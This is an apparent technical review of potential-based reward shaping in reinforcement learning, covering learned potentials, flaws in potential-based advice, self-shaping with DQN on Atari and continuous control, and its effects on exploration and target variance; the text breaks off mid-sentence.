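Dividing a state space into blocks is difficult when the agent observes a robot arm through 25 numbers. Okudo and Yamada, in *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation*, divide each run into stages instead. A person names subgoals in order, and the agent's stage is the number of them it has reached. Two subgoals therefore give three stages, each with one value. When the agent reaches the next subgoal, it updates the value of the finished stage from the discounted rewards it collected there and the value of the new stage. The difference between the two stage values is used in the shaping reward.

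They collected two subgoals each from ten people for two navigation tasks. Four Rooms is a grid with hallways between the rooms. In Pinball, the agent pushes a ball past obstacles to a target. They also tried random subgoals, and a fixed potential that was positive only at the subgoals. The table gives the average number of episodes before the agent could finish within 50 steps in Four Rooms and 500 in Pinball:

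| Method | Four Rooms | Pinball |
|---|---|---|
| Learned stage values, human subgoals | 33 | 115 |
| Learned stage values, random subgoals | 36 | 147 |
| No shaping | 52 | 163 |
| Fixed potential at human subgoals | 60 | 157 |

Human subgoals improved little on random ones in Four Rooms, perhaps because about 65 percent of the random subgoals already lay on an optimal route. They mattered more in Pinball, where only about 20 percent did. The fixed potential used the same human knowledge but was slower than no shaping in Four Rooms, so learning the stage values helped there.

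In the third task, a robot arm had to pick up a box and move it. Five people proposed the same two subgoals, reaching a position from which the arm could grasp the box and then grasping it. With these subgoals, the agent reached a success rate of 60 percent about 30 epochs earlier than without shaping. The final success rate was 67 percent with these subgoals, 63 percent without shaping, and 43 percent with random subgoals. Each average comes from only five training runs.

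Okudo and Yamada also compared their method with ordinary blocks of states, again using three values. Blocks did better in both navigation tasks, and stages did better with the robot arm. Stages gave no benefit at the start of training because all their values began at zero, so there was no shaping until the agent reached some reward.

The potential here depends on the agent's progress as well as its current state. If the agent passes through the same cell before and after reaching a subgoal, shaping subtracts a different potential each time. Unless the agent's state also records its progress, a single Q-value has to average over both cases.

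### Does the potential have to settle first?

Laud claims that an agent cannot converge before its potential does, which would limit all of these methods. In 2010 Grześ and Kudenko reported from their experiments that learning both at once can reach a stable solution. Okudo and Yamada rely on the 2012 theorem instead.

The target for the Q-values is Q* − W, so they cannot settle while W is still changing. With a small enough learning rate, however, the best action can become clear before W settles.

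### Turning advice into a potential

A parallel value function can also learn from rewards outside the task. A teacher may want to encourage particular actions, such as moving right, without knowing which states are valuable. A potential can cancel out this advice. If moving right has a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states, the shaping reward for moving from one to the other is 1 − 1 = 0 without discounting.

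In 2015 Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed to learn a potential whose shaping reward would equal the advice. Call the advice reward R†(s,a). An auxiliary function Φ(s,a) learns by TD updates from −R†, while the Q-values learn from the task. Once Φ has converged under a fixed policy, it satisfies

Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γE[ Φ(s',a') ]

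Moving the terms around gives the average shaping reward:

E[ γΦ(s',a') ] − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a)

This is why Φ has to learn from the negated advice. If every action earns advice of 1 and γ = 0.9, Φ converges to −10 everywhere, and the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. On a single move, the reward also varies with how far the next value of Φ is above or below its average. Before Φ has converged, its TD error distorts the reward further.

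Since the policy changes during learning, Harutyunyan and colleagues require the learning rate of the Q-values to become negligible compared with that of Φ. The policy then stays almost fixed while Φ adapts to it. They say this condition is necessary for Φ to capture the advice, but not for policy invariance.

They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received the advice as an ordinary reward got worse over time because it learned to collect the advice forever without reaching the goal. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal and learned significantly faster than one without advice.

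In the cart-pole task, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 10,000 steps. The advice encouraged moving in the direction of the lean. Over the last tenth of training, the agent averaged 9,982 steps with the advice potential, 9,511 with the advice added directly, and 5,115 with no advice. Each method used its own tuned discount factor. With a common factor of 0.8, the averages were 8,662, 6,357 and 5,115, respectively.

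### The objection

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that shaping does not change the optimal policy if Φ starts at zero. When they summed the shaping rewards from the first move onwards, every term cancelled except −Φ₀(s,a), which they had set to zero.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified the error. A Q-value describes the return from the moment the agent takes the action. If the same sum starts at that moment, t, it leaves the term −Φₜ(s,a), and the potential Φₜ(s,a) is no longer zero. This term differs between actions in the same state, so it can change which action looks best.

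The derivation of the shaping reward leads to the same conclusion. If that reward equals R† on average, the agent ends up learning the task R + R†, as if the designer had added the advice directly. The method therefore cannot both reproduce arbitrary advice in the reward and leave the greedy policy unaffected.

For example, suppose a state has two actions. "Finish" earns 1 and ends the run, while "stay" earns nothing and returns to the same state. With γ = 0.3, finishing at once is best, but a bad teacher gives advice of 1 for staying. If the agent always stays, Φ for staying converges to −1/0.7 ≈ −1.43, and the shaping reward is 0.3 × (−1.43) + 1.43 = 1. The shaped value of staying is then 1.43 and that of finishing is 1, so the agent stays forever. Adding Φ back gives 0 for staying and 1 for finishing, which restores the right choice.

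Behboudian and colleagues ran a similar test on a 2 × 2 grid with γ = 0.3, a reward of 1 at the goal and advice that favoured moving away from it. Over 50 runs, the agent using the 2015 method failed to converge to the shortest route. Raising the initial exploration rate from 10 percent to 30 or 50 percent did not help.

The earlier experiments did not reveal the fault because they used only good advice. By the argument above, even that advice should eventually have trapped the agent on the 20 × 20 grid, since the agent keeps receiving the advice reward for moving right against the wall. The learning rate of the Q-values shrank exponentially in that test, which may have stopped them from changing before the agent became trapped.

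### A correction that removes the benefit

The obvious correction is to choose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + Φₜ(s,a). With this correction, the agent found the optimal policy on the 2 × 2 grid even with bad advice, but good advice now slowed its learning. Behboudian and colleagues explain that Φ keeps becoming more negative for advised actions, so the correction subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

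Writing the agent's update in terms of the corrected value makes the cause clearer. Apart from moves that repeat the same state and action, the change in Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a) is

α × (ordinary TD error on the task) + β × (TD error of Φ)

where β is the learning rate of Φ. At the start, the TD error of Φ is −R†. With β = 0.1, the first time the agent takes an action with advice of 1, the corrected value of that action falls by 0.1. The correction has removed the advice from the agent's preferences and left a temporary push in the opposite direction.

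Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The Q-values learn only from the task, and Φ learns from −R† as before. When the agent acts greedily, it chooses the action with the highest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls linearly to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that, the agent is an ordinary learner with the experience the advice helped it collect, so the advice cannot change the policy it converges to.

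PIES found the optimal policy with bad advice on the small grid. With good advice, it learned faster than plain SARSA on the small grid, the 20 × 20 grid and cart-pole, though only slightly faster on the small grid. The rate at which ξ falls matters. The small-grid experiments used 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice, chosen from several candidates. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess or test several settings.

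### State potentials and action potentials

The objection does not apply in the same form to the coarse potentials of Grześ and Kudenko, or to self-shaping. In both cases the potential depends only on the state, so −Φₜ(s) is the same for every action at a given moment. PIES cannot use these potentials for the same reason. Its explicit bias must distinguish between actions, and subtracting ξΦ(s) would leave the agent's choice unchanged.

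A state potential doesn't need to start at zero to preserve policy invariance, and Okudo and Yamada found that starting there delays the benefit of shaping. For action potentials, starting at zero does not guarantee policy invariance.

The recent paper *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* builds a state potential with help from a model that interprets images and text, and keeps improving the potential throughout training. This potential could guide the agent before it has found any reward, which a second value function starting at zero cannot do.

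It is less clear how quickly a learned potential should change. Harutyunyan and colleagues' method requires the potential to be learned much faster than the policy, and Burden and Kudenko found that a slow one can do harm. But a fast-changing potential also gives the agent a faster-moving target. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between adaptation speed and learner stability as unresolved.

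## How a self-derived potential affects exploration

Self-shaping multiplies the agent's existing value estimates, so it has no effect until those estimates differ between states. It can strengthen the effect of a reward the agent has already found, but it cannot help the agent find its first reward. If every Q-value starts at zero and the agent has received no reward, the potential and the shaping reward are zero everywhere, so the agent explores exactly as an unshaped one does. In the corridor with fifty states, both agents take 2,550 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time.

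### Noise from an untrained network

A neural network's value estimates don't start at zero. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko sampled the outputs of untrained DQNs on two control tasks and found that they tended to lie between −1 and 1. With η = 2 and γ = 0.99, moving from a state with an estimate of 0.2 to one with an estimate of 0.5 earns a shaping reward of 0.59, even though both estimates come from random weights.

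An unshaped agent also has this noise in its targets, because it bootstraps from the next state's estimate, but self-shaping multiplies the noise by 1 + η. If two actions lead to states whose estimates differ by 0.3, their targets differ by 0.297 without shaping and by 0.891 with η = 2. The agent may then keep moving in one direction for longer than it would with random moves, but that direction is unrelated to the goal or to unvisited states. Random potentials slowed a lone agent in Devlin and Kudenko's maze.

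The noise could have had little effect on the earliest moves in the Atari tests. Adamczyk and colleagues began training after 50,000 steps and lowered ε from 1 to 0.02 over the first million steps, so at least 95 percent of the moves before training were random for every value of η.

### Optimistic starting values

A common way to make a greedy agent explore is to start every Q-value too high. Each action then disappoints the agent, its entry falls, and the agent tries another. Suppose every entry starts at c. For a move that does not end the run, the first self-shaped TD error is

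r + γ(1 + η)c − ηc − c = r − (1 − γ)(1 + η)c

With γ = 0.99, c = 1, η = 2 and no reward, the error is −0.03, compared with −0.01 without shaping. The optimistic estimate therefore shrinks three times as fast per update. If the only action in a state leads back to that state without reward, and α = 0.1, the estimate halves after 231 updates with shaping and 693 without.

The entries also fall to smaller final values. With η = 2, a state worth 0.5 in the original task settles at 0.167, so an initial value of 1 is six times the final value instead of twice.

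These two effects combine exactly when the agent always acts greedily. It then updates only entries that are the highest in their state, and for those entries self-shaping is ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of α(1 + η) and a reward of r/(1 + η). Multiplying the whole table by 1 + η restores the original rewards without changing how the actions rank. The self-shaped agent in this example therefore makes the same choices as an unshaped greedy agent with a learning rate of 0.3 and initial values of 3.

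Whether this prolongs exploration depends on how optimistic the start was. The table compares the worthless looping state with another state that the agent has already learned. It gives the number of updates before the looping state's estimate drops below the known state's estimate:

| Original value of the known state | No shaping | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 106 | 401 |
| 0.5 | 693 | 597 |
| 0.1 | 2,302 | 1,133 |

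Self-shaping prolongs mild optimism and shortens strong optimism, and the effect switches at a known value of about 0.58. It can also make a pessimistic start optimistic. For example, initial values of 0.5 are too low for a state worth 0.9, but with η = 2 they act like initial values of 1.5.

Multiplying a table of zeros by 1 + η leaves it unchanged, so starting at zero is still optimistic when every step gives a reward of −1. A greedy self-shaped agent then explores as an unshaped agent with a higher learning rate would. This equivalence fails for an ε-greedy agent whenever a random move updates an entry that is not the highest.

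### Returning to familiar places

The first reward an agent finds may not be the best one. Suppose a fork leads left to a goal worth 1 and right to a goal worth 10, and the agent has reached the left goal once and the right goal never. With α = 0.1, the state just before the left goal has an estimate of 0.1. If γ = 0.9, the next move left from the fork raises the entry for going left from 0 to 0.009 without shaping and to 0.027 with η = 2, while the entry for going right stays at 0.

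An ε-greedy agent behaves the same way with both tables because it uses only the ranking of the actions. It goes right only on random moves. A softmax agent also responds to the size of the gap between Q-values, which it divides by a temperature before taking exponentials. At a temperature of 0.01, it goes right 29 percent of the time without shaping and 6 percent with it. Self-shaping therefore makes this agent return to the mediocre goal more often while it is learning. The difference fades as the values converge, because the final action gaps are the same as in the original task.

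Estimates that are still wrong can also change the ranking of actions, which affects ε-greedy agents too. Suppose one action's entry is 0.1 and another's is 0, but the second action leads to a worthless state that the agent overestimates at 0.5. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, trying the second action once raises its entry to 0.05 without shaping and to 0.13 with η = 2, so only the self-shaped agent now prefers it. The detour may be short, because self-shaping also corrects the greedy entry in the overestimated state faster.

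Shaping can also make it easier for the agent to abandon a mediocre success. Suppose both actions in a state end the run, one with a reward of 0.3 that the agent has fully learned and the other with a reward of 1 that it has never tried. At α = 0.1, the agent comes to prefer the better action after trying it four times without shaping, or twice with η = 2. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.05 tries the better action about once in 40 runs, so shaping saves it about 80 runs. An unshaped agent with a learning rate of 0.3 would also need only two tries.

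### When a potential guides the first choices

Müller and Kudenko studied how initial Q-values and the task's own rewards affect shaping with a fixed potential. If every entry starts at the same value Q₀, the first update raises an entry only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

An agent that prefers higher entries then repeats the action, or avoids it if the inequality is reversed. To guide exploration, shaping should put moves to a higher potential above this threshold and all other moves at or below it.

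Even with V* as the potential, Q-learning on a 25 × 25 grid did not converge within 100,000 steps when its entries started at 1 or −1. When they start at 1, trying any action at first lowers its entry, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. When they start at −1, even a wrong move can raise its entry, so the agent repeats whatever it happened to try first. Starting at zero worked quickly but took longer to become stable, because an untried action looked as good as an optimal one. Starting slightly below zero solved this. The paper gives this value as 0.01, but the argument requires −0.01.

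Setting initial values is difficult in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential of every non-terminal state by b/(γ − 1), which adds b to the reward of each move between such states. Choosing

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the usual reward per step, removes both Q₀ and r from the condition. The agent then prefers a move exactly when its unshifted shaping reward is positive. With γ = 0.95, Q₀ = 1 and r = 0, for example, b is 0.05 and every potential falls by 1.

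The experiment used a grid with initial values of −1, 0 and 1 and a potential based on the distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the optimal route within 250,000 steps only if b matched the formula. When every step gave a reward of −1, again only the matching b worked, and its runs either converged very quickly or failed completely. In this second case b is about 1, which lowers the potentials by about 20. Since terminal potentials must be zero, ending a run anywhere gives a shaping reward of roughly 20, even when the run ends because it reached the time limit of 250 steps. Some agents learned to return to the place where a run had timed out.

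With DQN and γ = 0.99, initial outputs between −1 and 1 change the required b by at most 0.01, so the reward per step matters far more:

- In Cart Pole, each step earns 1 and the potential rewarded an upright pole. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster than without shaping, while those with a positive b performed close to zero.
- In Mountain Car, each step costs 1 and the potential was the car's speed. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies.

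Under this condition, self-shaping has a weakness at the start. If all Q-values equal c, the potential is ηc everywhere, and the shaping reward is −(1 − γ)ηc for every move. This shifts the reward in the wrong direction. With γ = 0.99, c = 1, η = 2 and no task reward, self-shaping adds −0.02 to each move, while the formula requires +0.01. The potential can't favour any state until the agent has discovered differences between states.

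Müller and Kudenko also warn that changing a potential during training can leave the existing Q-values too high or too low for the new shaping rewards. They leave this problem to future work.

### Shifting every reward

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, make the agent optimistic without changing its initial values by adding the same negative constant to every reward. In a task that never ends, a constant of −0.5 with γ = 0.99 lowers all optimal values by 50, so a network with outputs near zero starts about 50 too high. A positive constant makes the agent cautious.

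This kind of optimism works before the agent has visited a state. The agent receives a novelty bonus only after its first visit, which a greedy agent may never make. Sun and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Self-shaping has the same problem, because the potential of an unvisited state reflects only its initial estimate or whatever the network generalises from other states.

The experiments covered Mountain Car and four navigation tasks, with ten runs each. DQN with a shift of −0.5 explored better than plain DQN. Another experiment added random network distillation, which gives a bonus in states where a trained network still predicts the output of a fixed random network badly. This bonus is always positive, so it has the same effect as pessimistic initial value estimates, and DQN did worse with it than without it. Shifting the bonus by −1 made DQN with the bonus better than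 plain DQN, and a shift of −1.5 worked better still.

In continuous control, one method trains three value networks with shifts of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and picks one at random to guide the policy. It outperformed TD3, the algorithm it builds on, in all five locomotion tasks.

Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential without the correction at terminal states, so it can change the optimal policy in tasks where episodes end. In Cart Pole, a shift of −1.5 would make the reward for each step −0.5, and the best policy would be to drop the pole as soon as possible.

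An agent could use a reward shift and self-shaping together. If its value estimates start at zero and it acts greedily, self-shaping doesn't change the initial optimism from the shift and only raises the effective learning rate.

### What a potential would need to know

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, analyse exploration with a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the state includes everything the agent has observed so far. A policy for this process is a complete learning algorithm, and the best one explores exactly as much as is worthwhile given prior beliefs about the task. They split the value of a state into two parts:

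- The value of opportunity is what the agent's position would be worth to the best learner if it had observed nothing yet.
- The value of information is how much the agent's observations add to that.

Searching an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows down where the goal can be. A bonus for surprise can keep an agent watching a television that changes channels at random, even though the agent learns nothing useful from it.

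Self-shaping has no term for the value of information. An unexplored room with an estimated value of zero gets a potential of zero, even if looking inside would reveal where the goal is. The potential also adds no prior knowledge about where reward might be found, beyond what the initial values contain.

Lidayan and colleagues allow the potential to depend on the agent's whole history. They prove that rewards built from such potentials, and no other added rewards, always preserve the best learning algorithm. A self-shaping potential is one of these, because the agent's history determines its Q-table once any random choices are fixed. But in their theorem, only an outer program that searches for a good learning algorithm receives the shaping rewards, while the learning agent receives the original rewards. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent trained on its own shaped rewards will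 learn well.

The second theorem covers ordinary agents. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, any policy that maximises the shaped return eventually comes as close as desired to the optimum. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, so it can no longer give one policy much advantage over another. It does not have to return to zero after each run, which suits information that stays useful. Self-shaping does not meet the theorem's condition, because its potential falls whenever the agent moves from a state it values at 0.5 to one it values at 0.1, or corrects an overestimate.

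In the simplest test, an agent chose among 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. With this shaping, DQN tried more levers than it did without it and still settled on the right one. When DQN instead received a bonus for varied choices, it kept switching between the right lever and others.

A harder test used Mountain Car over ten runs with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. Rewarding the car directly for its distance from the valley floor taught it to avoid the goal and collect that reward instead. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential preserved the optimal policy but did not help, possibly because the car lost the shaping reward each time it rolled back. Using a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far as the potential helped the car find the goal sooner. This potential rose before the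 car first reached the goal, when a self-derived potential would have contained no information about the goal.

In another experiment, a program learned a strategy for choosing between two levers over ten pulls, where one lever paid out with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. Directly rewarding each pull of the first lever that paid out made the program stick with that lever too often, even when it was the worse one. Using the number of those pulls as a potential instead sped up training without changing which strategy was best.

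### A shape-scale for each state

Adamczyk and colleagues suggest replacing η with a function η(s), which could depend on how often the agent has visited a state or on the size of its errors there. Their convergence proof still holds if η(s) is fixed and lies between zero and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) in every state. The values then converge to V*(s)/(1 + η(s)), and the action gaps remain unchanged. Adamczyk and colleagues leave the idea to future work, and apparently no one has published a test of it.

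One possible rule is η(s) = 1/√(N(s) + 1), where N(s) is the number of visits to s. Suppose two neighbouring states both have a value estimate of 0.2, but the agent has visited one 99 times and the other never. Their potentials are 0.02 and 0.2, so with γ = 0.9, moving from the visited state to the unvisited one earns a shaping reward of 0.16. If η were 1 everywhere, the same move would earn −0.02.

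When both estimates are zero, both potentials are zero whatever the visit counts, so this rule still doesn't help the agent find its first reward. If every step has a cost, the estimates are usually negative and the rule discourages exploration. With estimates of −2, the same move earns −1.6. Reversing the rule would fix this but would discourage exploration when estimates are positive. The scale also changes with every visit, so the potential changes even when the value estimates stay the same.

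Existing methods combine visit counts with learned values in other ways. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes ExploRS, which adds a visit-count bonus to a learned shaping reward. In *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025), the bonus depends on both visit counts and learned bounds on the values, and an action tried at most once gets the largest bonus allowed. Because both methods add the bonus instead of multiplying a value estimate by it, they can encourage exploration where the agent has found no reward.

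Bahrpeyma describes a method that samples each success rate used for shaping from a probability distribution. The samples vary widely when there is little data, which encourages exploration, and become more reliable as evidence accumulates.

Visits only roughly measure what an agent can learn. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a three-state example in which an agent rewarded for spreading its visits across states always chooses an uninformative random state and stays there. A shape-scale based on visits could likewise draw an agent to unfamiliar states where it learns nothing about the task.

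## Results and instability with deep networks

Adamczyk and colleagues tested self-shaping with neural networks on 40 Atari games and three continuous-control tasks. Self-shaping raised the median Atari score by a third, with an η about 400 times larger than the convergence proof allows at γ = 0.99. They did not compare it with simpler changes that could have similar effects.

### The change to DQN

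DQN's online network chooses the actions and changes with every update. Its target network, which the agent replaces with a copy of the online network at set intervals, supplies the value of the next state. V_on(s) and V_tgt(s) are the highest Q-values that the online and target networks give in state s. The ordinary training target is r + γV_tgt(s').

Self-shaping changes the reward just before the agent computes this target:

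r ← r + η[ γV_on(s') − V_on(s) ]

Suppose a sampled move earned no reward, the online network's value estimates are 0.5 for s and 0.6 for s', and the target network's estimate for s' is 0.58. With γ = 0.99 and η = 2, the shaping reward is 2 × (0.594 − 0.5) = 0.188, which raises the target from 0.574 to 0.762. Shaping requires no extra moves in the game, but the agent has to run each next state through both networks.

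The Atari set-up treated the loss of a life as the end of a run. With a terminal potential of zero, losing a life in a state valued at 0.5 therefore gives a shaping reward of −1 at η = 2. That is as large as any penalty from the game, because the set-up reduced every game reward to −1, 0 or 1.

### The Atari results

Each agent trained for 10 million steps. The researchers tried η = 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, with five random seeds per game and setting. This came to 1,400 training runs and about 1,600 days of computing on a single graphics processor. They then picked the nonzero η with the highest average score in each game and compared it with unshaped DQN:

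| Change in score with the best nonzero η | Games |
|---|---|
| Gain of more than 100 percent | 5 |
| Gain of 10 to 100 percent | 16 |
| No change, or a gain of up to 10 percent | 13 |
| Loss | 6 |

They also report human-normalised scores, where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is a human tester's score. The median across the 40 games rose from 45 to 60 percent. Shaped agents were already well ahead after about 1.5 million steps, and for several values of η they stayed ahead until the end of training.

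An η of about 2 gave the best overall result, measured by the median score averaged over all of training. Larger values did worse, and negative values did even worse than η = 10, although the convergence proof covers every η between −1 and 0.

### Choosing η on the same runs

The per-game gains are biased upwards because the researchers chose the best of six settings on the same five seeds they used to measure the gain. Some settings score well by luck, and choosing the highest average favours them.

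To estimate the size of this effect, suppose shaping does nothing and the scores of single runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 percent of their mean. An average over five runs then has a standard deviation of about 9 percent, and the best of six such averages is typically 11 percent above the true mean. The best shaped setting would appear to beat the baseline by more than 10 percent in about 22 of the 40 games. It would appear to lose in about 6, because the unshaped setting would be the best of the seven settings in one game out of seven.

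The reported counts are 21 and 6. The 20 percent in this calculation is an assumption, but the one in seven does not depend on it. The small number of losses is therefore not evidence that self-shaping is safe.

Luck of this size could not produce the gains of more than 100 percent in those five games. Those gains could come from much noisier scores or a real effect, but a percentage gain can also be large because the baseline score is close to zero.

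The rise in the median is stronger evidence. The learning curves appear to use one η for all 40 games, so a lucky setting in a single game has little effect on the median. The overall score also rose with η up to about 2 and then fell, a more orderly pattern than one would expect from noise alone.

Running the chosen η again on new seeds would remove the bias. One could also choose η on a few games and test it on the rest, much as Bellemare and colleagues did for advantage learning. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest setting η = 0 in games where shaping hurts performance, but finding those games requires training with several values first.

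### Continuous control

With continuous actions, an agent can't check every action to find the highest Q-value. Adamczyk and colleagues therefore used TD3, which trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their values. They used the estimated value of the chosen action as the potential. This potential subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so shaping can help the action-choosing network only by changing how the value estimates develop.

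The results became weaker as the tasks became harder:

- In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright and balances it. Over 20 runs of 20,000 steps per setting, self-shaping improved on TD3 and worked well across a range of large η values. A negative η made it worse.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot learns to hop forwards. The best η gave a slight gain, which the researchers say may not be statistically significant.
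- In Humanoid, a simulated human body learns to walk. They found no significant gain for any η they tried.

Pendulum gives a reward at every step, so its result provides little evidence about the sparse rewards that motivate shaping. The Hopper and Humanoid agents used the same settings as the Pendulum agent, except for a lower learning rate and a later start to training. The researchers suggest that more tuning might help in Humanoid.

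### Whether Adam removes the learning-rate effect

The Atari gain could come from larger steps, since when values are stored in a table, self-shaping acts like multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same factor. The optimiser, which turns gradients into changes to the network's parameters, complicates this explanation.

The researchers built on Stable-Baselines3's *DQN*, which uses Adam as its default optimiser. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. Its step is the first average divided by the square root of the second, multiplied by the learning rate. If every gradient triples, the numerator and denominator both triple and the step stays the same. Adam therefore cancels the factor of 1 + η in the gradient.

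It does not cancel the smaller rewards. Suppose a single parameter holds the value of a state and starts at 0. With the learning rate of 0.0001 from the Atari runs, it moves by about 0.0001 per update as long as the gradient keeps its sign. If the state is worth 1, an unshaped agent needs about 10,000 updates to reach that value. With η = 2, the value settles at one third, so steps of the same size reach it in about 3,300 updates.

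The learning-rate explanation therefore remains possible in a different form. If it is right, an unshaped agent should get much of the same speed-up from dividing its rewards by three or tripling its learning rate. The study includes neither comparison. The calculation is also rough, because a real network starts with random outputs and each parameter affects many states.

Adam does not remove the other part of the update, in which self-shaping pushes the values of non-greedy actions further down, as advantage learning does. This changes the direction of the step as well as its size. Stable-Baselines3 also clips the gradient norm to 10 before Adam uses the gradient. Noisy targets cause the gradient to reach this limit more often, so self-shaped and unshaped runs may differ in how often clipping occurs.

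### How errors enter the target

At η = 2 and γ = 0.99, the self-shaping target weights the next state's value by 2.97 and the current state's value by −2. Without shaping, these weights are 0.99 and 0.

Suppose the errors in the two values are independent and have the same variance σ², and the online and target networks make the same error in the next state. The variance of the resulting error in the target is

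[ γ²(1 + η)² + η² ] σ²

At η = 2 this is 12.8σ², about 13 times the 0.98σ² without shaping. If the two errors are identical, the shaping reward adds only 2 × (0.99 − 1) = −0.02 times the error, so the total weight is 0.97, compared with 0.99 without shaping.

Most cases lie in between. If the errors have a correlation of c, the expression in brackets falls by 2cγη(1 + η). The table gives the variance relative to unshaped DQN at γ = 0.99:

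| η | Independent errors | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 13 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 25 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 62 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 223 | 23 | 3.0 | 0.81 |

Atari should be close to the right-hand columns. The network's input is the four most recent frames, so two consecutive inputs share three of them. The network usually gives such similar inputs similar outputs, so the errors are probably similar too. This may be why η = 2 is usable at all. At η = 10, the variance is three times the usual even when the errors have a correlation of 0.99, which could explain part of the decline in performance.

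The table assumes that the errors don't depend on η. If they shrink in proportion to the values, a self-shaped agent with η = 2 has errors one third as large, and even independent errors raise the variance only about 1.45-fold. The action gaps keep their original size, so this much noise would do little more to worsen the choice of actions. Adamczyk and colleagues did not report how accurate their value estimates were, so their results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

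### Overestimation

Q-learning's overestimation can build up from one state to the next. If the value estimates of two equally good actions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the higher estimate is too high by 0.056 on average. The next update passes this excess to the preceding state, where taking the maximum adds more. In a task that never ends, the excess can grow to 0.056/(1 − γ), which is 5.6 at γ = 0.99.

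Self-shaping passes on a shared error with a weight of γ − η(1 − γ), so the same excess grows to

0.056 / [ (1 + η)(1 − γ) ]

At η = 2 this is 1.9, one third as much. But the state values are also one third as large, so the relative overestimation is the same.

Overestimation that differs between states does more harm than uniform overestimation, because it can change the ranking of the actions. Suppose the current state is overestimated by 0.1 and the next one by 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.198 too high without shaping and 0.394 too high with η = 2. If the two errors are swapped, the target is 0.099 too high without shaping and 0.103 too low with it. A larger η therefore enlarges the more harmful errors, while slightly reducing the uniform ones.

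### Why the online network gave better results

Adamczyk and colleagues also tried taking the potential from the target network, but self-shaping no longer gave a clear gain. They had expected the opposite, since the target network exists to keep learning stable. In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) proved that a well-chosen refresh interval can guarantee convergence under mild conditions, even with neural networks and old data. Bahrpeyma suggested using the target network for the potential with a similar aim of stability.

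A possible explanation is that the subtracted term −ηV(s) counteracts errors in the value estimate, but overshoots when it is computed from an outdated estimate. For example, in the state before a goal worth 1, with η = 2, the value should settle at 0.333. Suppose both networks currently value this state at 0.633, which is 0.3 too high. The subtracted potential then lowers the target by an extra 0.6. If the potential comes from the online network, this extra amount shrinks as the estimate falls, and the estimate stops at 0.333. If it comes from the target network, the target stays at 1 − 2 × 0.633 = −0.267 until the next refresh, so the estimate moves toward a value that is 0.6 too low.

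The damage depends on how far the estimate moves before the refresh. If it covers a fraction f of the distance, the error is multiplied by 1 − f(1 + η). The Atari agents refreshed the target network every 1,000 steps and trained once every four steps, so they made 250 updates in between. In a table with η = 2, this gives:

- With a learning rate of 0.001, the estimate covers 22 percent of the distance, and the error falls to about a third.
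- With a learning rate of 0.01, it covers 92 percent, and the error grows 1.76-fold with the opposite sign.

The default interval in Stable-Baselines3 is 10,000 steps, or 2,500 updates. With that interval, even a learning rate of 0.001 makes the error grow by a factor of 1.75. These learning rates are for a table and do not translate directly to the 0.0001 that the researchers used with a neural network.

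With the potential from the online network, a table behaves much better. Suppose the agent trains between refreshes until its values stop changing. They then satisfy

(1 + η)V_on(s) = maxₐ E[ r + γV_tgt(s') + γηV_on(s') ]

Let d be the largest error in the target network's values, compared with the final values V*/(1 + η), and e the largest error in the new online values. This equation implies (1 + η)e ≤ γd + γηe, and therefore

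e ≤ γd / [ 1 + η(1 − γ) ]

At γ = 0.99, each refresh multiplies the largest error by at most 0.99 without shaping, 0.971 with η = 2 and 0.9 with η = 10. The errors shrink for every positive η, so an η 400 times the proven limit need not cause divergence. The limit comes from an analysis of full sweeps, which use only old estimates, as if the potential came from the target network.

Self-shaping may differ from advantage learning, which worked better with the target network, because the two methods subtract different quantities. The correction in advantage learning is zero for the best action, so an outdated correction has no direct effect on the state's value. Self-shaping subtracts η times the whole value of the state.

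### Fresher values for the next state

The online potential has another effect, which appears when the TD error is rearranged with κ = η/(1 + η):

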